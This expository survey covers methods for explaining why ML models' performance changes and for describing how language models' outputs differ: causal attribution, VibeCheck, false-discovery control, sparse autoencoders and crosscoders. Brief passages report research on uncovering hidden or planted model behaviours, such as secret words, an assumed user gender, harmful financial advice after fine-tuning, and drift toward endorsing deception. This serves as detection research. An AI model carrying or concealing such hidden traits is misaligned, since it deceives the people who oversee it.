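When there are many variables, a classifier estimates the weights by learning to distinguish old examples from new ones. If the two datasets are equally large and the classifier gives an example a 75% chance of being new, the ratio is 75% to 25%, or 3. For a variable with causes, the method divides the ratio based on the variable and its causes by the ratio based on the causes alone.

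The direction of the causal arrows matters because the same increase in loss can have different causes. Suppose a model predicts $Y$ as $0.5X$. In the first case, $X$ equals $Y$ plus noise, and the average of $Y$ moves from 0 to 2. In the second, $Y$ equals $X$ plus noise, and the average of $X$ moves from 0 to 2. The expected squared error rises by 1 in both cases, but the rise should be attributed to $Y$ in the first and to $X$ in the second.

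### Experiments with the causal method

In simulated data with five variables, a known graph and 20,000 examples from each environment, the method attributed the performance drop only to mechanisms that Zhang and colleagues had changed. In one test they changed two mechanisms, and the method correctly attributed the whole drop to the one the model relied on, since a change in something the model hardly uses should not affect its performance. A simpler approach that treated every variable separately attributed performance loss to a feature whose mechanism had not changed, and another based on ordinary SHAP scores could not attribute any of the loss to the outcome's own mechanism.

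Researchers trained a model on real data to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from the South. They had removed some of the older patients from the training data to create a known shift. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Training with more older patients reduced the drop in performance by 36.6% and worked better than training only on the Southern patients or on both sets combined.

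The remedy's success is consistent with the attribution, but the remedy partly reversed a change that the researchers had made themselves. They did not test their explanation of the other 70% of the drop in this way. They attributed much of it to vital signs given age and other characteristics, and left for future work the question of whether acting on that would help.

The method was also applied to tissue images from five hospitals, where models trained at one hospital lost accuracy at the others. It attributed most of the loss to differences in the images and little to differences in how images relate to diagnoses. This fits earlier findings that adapting a model to unlabelled images from a new hospital helps. However, images from different hospitals can differ so much that a classifier tells them apart almost perfectly. Only a few images from the original hospital would then resemble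 those from the new one, and the result would depend heavily on the weights given to those few.

### Assumptions that the data cannot check

Zhang and colleagues state three assumptions. The first is that the causal graph is correct and includes every relevant variable. An analyst generally cannot determine an arrow's direction from data alone. In their simulations, a graph with a reversed arrow split the credit for one real change between two mechanisms. An analyst could therefore prefer the graph that needs the fewest changes, but this assumes that few things changed, which the analysis is partly meant to determine.

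A missing variable can make a shift in the population look like a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In the example with two groups, suppose the model is right for 80% of younger people in the second group and 50% of older ones. If the share of younger people in that group falls from two thirds to one third, the model's accuracy for the group falls from 70% to 60%, even though its accuracy at any given age is unchanged. The overall drop of 12.5 points is then due entirely to the change in the population. Without a record of age, however, the data look exactly as they would if the relation had changed, and the analyst would attribute 3.5 points of the drop to lower accuracy within the group.

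The second assumption is that the mechanisms can change independently. A hospital may change its treatments because it has started to admit sicker patients. The Shapley value would still include the combination of new patients and old treatments in its average, even though that combination may never occur, and two datasets are not enough to tell whether it could occur.

Analysts can use the data to partly check the third assumption, that everything found in the new environment also occurred in the old one. If a third group appears after deployment, no weighting of the old data can represent it. Such a group is easy to notice when there are only a few categories, but with many features, nearly every new patient has some combination of values that no old patient had.

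### Testing explanations instead of assuming them

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) avoids some of these requirements by estimating how much of a shift in outcomes a few chosen variables could explain. In this method, the new risk can depend on those variables, a set of baseline variables and the old risk. If readmissions fall uniformly across a hospital, the old risk alone explains the change, so none of it is attributed to the chosen variables.

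Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, treat each explanation of a performance drop as a hypothesis to test. Their method, SHIFT, also looks for affected subgroups, because an average can hide a serious failure. If accuracy fell by 20 points for a tenth of patients and stayed the same for the rest, overall accuracy would fall only from 85% to 83%.

The user first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop that matter. SHIFT then tests whether a covariate shift has caused a larger drop in any subgroup of at least that size, and does the same for an outcome shift. If a test finds such a subgroup, a second stage tests candidate explanations that each involve only a few variables, checking whether each accounts for the drop in every subgroup to within the chosen tolerance. A human expert then looks for the real cause among the candidates that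 pass.

This approach does not need a detailed causal graph. A wrong candidate can fail its test, whereas a method based on a causal graph still produces an attribution when the graph is wrong. Singh and colleagues report that the results led to targeted corrections that improved performance on real data. Their approach still fixes the order of the two shifts, with the population changing first, so its split in the worked example would be 7.5 and 5.0 points.

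The second stage also has a weakness when data are scarce. It rejects a candidate explanation only if the data contradict it, and a small dataset contradicts few of them. A long list of remaining explanations may then mean only that the test was too weak to reject them.

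## Describing how a model's outputs differ as a whole

A loss measures how wrong a model's answers are, not how it writes. Two language models with the same average loss may differ in how often they flatter the user, hedge or refuse. A single answer can't reveal such a tendency, because almost any model hedges sometimes. The target quantity is therefore the rate of a trait over many outputs. The explanation describes in plain language which traits differ in rate between two models, or between two conditions such as different instructions. The outputs come from finished models, whereas distributional influence compares the models that different random seeds produce.

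People find such differences hard to describe precisely. *Beyond One Output* (2026), an interview study of people who work with language models, found no shared way of measuring the variety of a set of texts. One participant had asked for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but every story was about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and the participant could not say whether that made the stories similar.

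### The common procedure

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, turned the task into a search for a statement that is true more often of one collection of texts than of another, such as "is military-related". A follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), guides the search with a goal. To compare two language models, researchers now generally do the following:

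1. They give both models the same prompts and collect the answers.
2. They set aside some of the prompts, with all their answers, for testing.
3. They show a language model, the proposer, pairs of answers to the remaining prompts and ask how the two models differ.
4. They ask another language model, the judge, how well each proposed description fits the held-out answers, without telling it which model wrote them.
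5. They test whether the rates differ by more than chance would explain.

If the models answered different prompts, one could seem more technical only because people had asked it more technical questions. Held-out answers are needed because a proposer can always find something that distinguishes the 20 pairs it was shown.

### The best of a hundred descriptions

Suppose the judge finds a trait in 12% of 500 outputs from one model and in 7% of 500 from another. The standard error of the difference is

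$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{500}+\frac{0.07\times0.93}{500}}\approx0.0185,$$

so the difference of 0.05 is about 2.7 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.7% of the time. That is convincing for one description fixed in advance.

A difference of 2.7 standard errors is not convincing for the best of 100 descriptions. If none of them described a real difference and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 2.7 standard errors is $1-0.993^{100}$, or about 50%. Researchers can solve this problem by picking the best description on one set of outputs and testing only that one on a held-out set. The problem remains if they test all 100 descriptions on the held-out set.

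The strictest common correction divides the usual 5% limit by the number of descriptions. With 100 descriptions, a difference must reach about 3.5 standard errors, as 14% against 7% would. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false descriptions among those reported. It sorts the p-values (the chances of a difference at least as large if the true rates were equal) and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\times0.05/100$. The description in the example would pass only if about 15 of the 100 had evidence at least as strong.

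Without any correction, false discoveries seem to be very common. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, had language models look for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as when a model answers without hedging or writes longer recipes in French than in English. The methods they took from earlier work reported the searching model's conclusions unchecked, and had false discovery rates between about 0.4 and nearly 1. They estimated these rates by trying to replicate each pattern with 100 new queries.

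They then added a statistical test based on e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect, so a large value would be surprising if there were none. One way to convert a p-value to an e-value is $1/(2\sqrt p)$, which turns 0.007 into about 6. E-values are useful here because they can be multiplied across successive batches of outputs. With 100 descriptions and a false discovery limit of 10%, a single discovery requires an e-value of at least 1,000, which four batches with e-values of about 6 would give.

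This correction brought the false discovery rates down to around the 10% limit, but the methods also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Part of the loss arises because researchers must fix the maximum number of descriptions in advance. If they allow for 100 but test only 20, they still need an e-value of 1,000, although 200 would be enough. The new method, DISCO, uses the number tested, after an adjustment to the limit. In DISCO's basic form, the program that chooses what to test next sees only a coarse summary of the evidence so far. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods that offer the same guarantee. The replications used prompts written in the same way, so they don't show that the patterns would hold for prompts written differently.

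### VibeCheck and errors by the judge

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes differences between models' outputs as "vibes", scales such as formal to friendly. Two judge models compare each pair of answers and score the first model as lower (−1), equal (0) or higher (1) on the scale. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and its score counts as 0 if its verdict depends on the order. VibeCheck discards a vibe if the judges agree too little or if its average score is below 0.05. It then looks for new vibes in the pairs whose answers the existing vibes don't distinguish.

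The threshold of 0.05 is low. With 500 pairs and a judge that never calls a tie, chance would put the average at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the vibes as a set. On held-out conversations, they correctly predicted which answer came from Llama 3 70B and which from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a list of ten common traits written in advance. Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. But the vibes correctly predicted which answer users preferred only about 60% of the time, no better than the fixed list.

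Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's results with 200 people's descriptions of how ChatGPT's answers differ from human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences. It missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and sticks more strictly to the question, perhaps because the proposer was a GPT model with similar weaknesses.

Errors by the judge can hide a difference between models or create a false one. Suppose a judge detects hedging in 80% of the answers that contain it and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. True rates of 12% and 7% would then appear as 14% and 10.25%, which shrinks the gap from 5 points to 3.75. Suppose instead that both models hedge in 7% of their answers, but one writes longer answers and the judge wrongly reports hedging more often in long answers, so that its false reports rise to 10% for that model. The measured rates would be 14.9% and 10.25%. Collecting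 more outputs would make this false difference more statistically significant, and neither correcting for multiple tests nor swapping the order of the answers would remove it, so people need to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

### Recovering planted differences

One way to test the whole procedure is to create a known difference and check whether the procedure finds it. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared a Gemini model with and without an instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. They grouped the prompts by topic. For each topic, a proposer saw about 20 pairs of answers and wrote one description of how they differed. A judge then scored held-out answers from 0 to 100 according to which model the description suggested they came from, and they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg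 procedure to the results.

They repeated the test four times per persona, using prompts about the 35 other personas. At least one description matched the planted persona every time. This is encouraging, but an explicit instruction is a strong intervention, and one match in 35 is a lenient standard. Nearly every topic yielded a description that passed the test, but only 65% yielded one that matched the persona. The other descriptions usually named related but less specific traits. A description can therefore pass by helping a judge tell two models apart, even if it misses what was changed.

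Pope and colleagues then studied three real changes to language models. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs, and the column headings give the number proposed. BOLD contains prompts designed to elicit stereotypes, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

| Change to the model | Persona statements (135) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
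| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model drifted into politics, often that of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, even when asked about an entertainer. It also endorsed dominance and deception more often. A standard test that measures only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no change. The unlearned model left more blanks and made more factual mistakes when completing text about people and things.

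Pope and colleagues take the zero for unlearning as a sign that the procedure does not invent differences. This result is some evidence of that, but the unlearned model does differ from the original. A stricter test would compare two sets of outputs from the same model, because any description that passed would then be false.

Vague and compound descriptions are also a problem. "Produces better responses" can fit almost any pair, since a judge can always find some way one answer is better. A description such as "more cautious, more formal and longer" can pass when only the length differs. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours compound descriptions, because every extra clue helps the judge. Testing each part separately would show which parts are true, but would require correcting for more tests.

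### Proposals from a sparse autoencoder

The proposals can also come from a sparse autoencoder instead of a language model that reads a few pairs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another model's activations down into features, like the ones for familiar names described earlier. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) feeds all the texts through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, whichever model wrote them, and records which features each text activates. It then looks for features that are active in more texts from one model than from the other. Each feature already has a label, such as "mentions of dogs", which another language model wrote after seeing examples.

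On collections with known differences in film genre or tone, the top five features scored 0.75 and 0.8 for similarity to the true difference, on a scale where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related. For unlabelled outputs, a language model summarised the 200 strongest features in at most ten descriptions, which a judge then checked. One finding was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. It cost two to eight times as much to have language models propose the differences directly.

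The autoencoder had 61,521 labelled features, which makes the multiple-testing problem much worse. If all of them were common enough for the earlier calculation to apply, about 430 would differ by at least 2.7 standard errors between two identical models by chance. The ranking therefore provides only candidate differences, which still need to be tested on new outputs.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, ran such a test for both kinds of proposal. They used 1,000 prompts from real conversations to find differences and 500 others to check them. They also separated two quantities that earlier scores had combined. Frequency is how often a description applies to a pair of answers, and accuracy is how often it then points to the right model. A description that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right gets a combined score of 0.1,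 and so does one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time, although the two are useful for different purposes.

| Models compared | Found by a language model | Found with a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, much shorter answers, false facts | Harmful advice presented as simple solutions, aggressive business strategies |
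| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is female | Shorter and more repetitive answers, false facts | Shorter and more repetitive answers |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables and headings | More pipe and hyphen characters, more mathematical symbols |

The two approaches had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but the language model's descriptions were less tied to particular words and symbols. Counting confirmed some of the findings. The Qwen model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, and the share of Gemini answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The description of harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the pairs, so a smaller set of prompts could easily have missed it.

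Neither approach found the planted assumption about the user's gender. The model did show it when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Even on those, 200 answers per prompt from each model showed no significant difference. The judge was also inconsistent. It labelled one answer containing "especially for women" as assuming a female user, but not another containing the same phrase. A list of differences therefore always depends on the prompts used, and a short list does not show that two models behave alike on other prompts.

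### Comparing internal features

Someone with access to both models' activations can look for changes that do not appear in the sampled outputs. Researchers call this model diffing, a term that Kempf and colleagues also use for comparing outputs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes features that exist in only one model from shared features that the models use differently.

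Comparing two models can work even on text unrelated to how they differ. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to every possible next token, since fine-tuning may shift these scores without changing the token the model picks. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries to describe differences in activations in words. Its tests include models with a secret word, and none of the prompts mention the word or invite the hidden behaviour. One baseline is an agent that sees no activations and can send each model at most five prompts. This baseline is sensible because looking inside a model is worth the trouble only if it reveals more than questioning the model does.

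A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models at once. For a text $x$, feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$ but a separate direction in each model. Leaving out constants, the crosscoder rebuilds the activations as

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}},$$

where "base" is the original model and "chat" is the version fine-tuned for conversation. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has length zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model, so it is natural to conclude that fine-tuning created it.

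*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this conclusion is often wrong. The original crosscoder keeps few features active with a penalty proportional to the lengths of both directions, and this penalty causes two artefacts.

**Complete shrinkage** occurs when the penalty shrinks a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature contributes 2 to the chat model's activations and 0.7 to the base model's, and training sets each length $d$ to minimise $(c-d)^2+1.6\,d$, where $c$ is the true contribution. The best length is $c-0.8$, or zero if that is negative. This gives 1.2 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so the feature looks new to the chat model although the base model already had it at about a third of the strength.

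**Latent decoupling** occurs when the crosscoder represents one shared concept as two separate features. A shared feature with length 1 in both models has a penalty of 2 when its strength is 1. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same direction have penalties of 1 each, which also add up to 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature.

Minder and colleagues detected both artefacts by measuring how well a supposedly new feature explains the base model's activations, relative to the chat model's. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.7/2 = 0.35, whereas a truly new feature would have a ratio near zero. They trained a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and most of its 3,176 "chat-only" features were affected. They then replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. Under this limit, splitting a concept in two counts as two active features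 instead of one, and nothing shrinks the lengths. This version produced fewer apparent chat-only features but more real ones, including features for false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusal.

Comparing separately trained autoencoders is even riskier. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B that differed only in random seed shared just 30% of their features. A feature found by only one autoencoder may therefore not reflect any difference between the models. One autoencoder may also have a single feature for legal language where another has separate features for contracts and court rulings. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) adds that two features can match in direction but activate on different texts or affect the output differently.

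Researchers have also extended crosscoders to narrower changes and to unrelated models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that a grader using its features could identify the purpose of a model's fine-tuning about as well as a method whose agent can question the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different developers, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It checks relevant features by steering, which shows whether a feature can change the output but not why only one of the models has it.

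### From a tendency to its cause

A correct description of a tendency does not establish its cause. The drift towards Albania is a good clue, because one of the ten edited facts concerned its capital, Tirana. Pope and colleagues suggest that the edits spilled over into other subjects. One could test this by making ten edits about a different part of the world and checking whether the model drifts towards that region instead.

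Jiang and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause by applying their method to training data. In a sample of the examples used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model, they noticed that answers to mathematical prompts often contained "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote those examples. When they varied the features of new prompts one at a time, Tulu 3 used the phrase mainly for problems that had several parts and involved a character, even for some programming questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model but different fine-tuning, never used it. Retraining Tulu 3 without those examples would show whether they are the whole cause.
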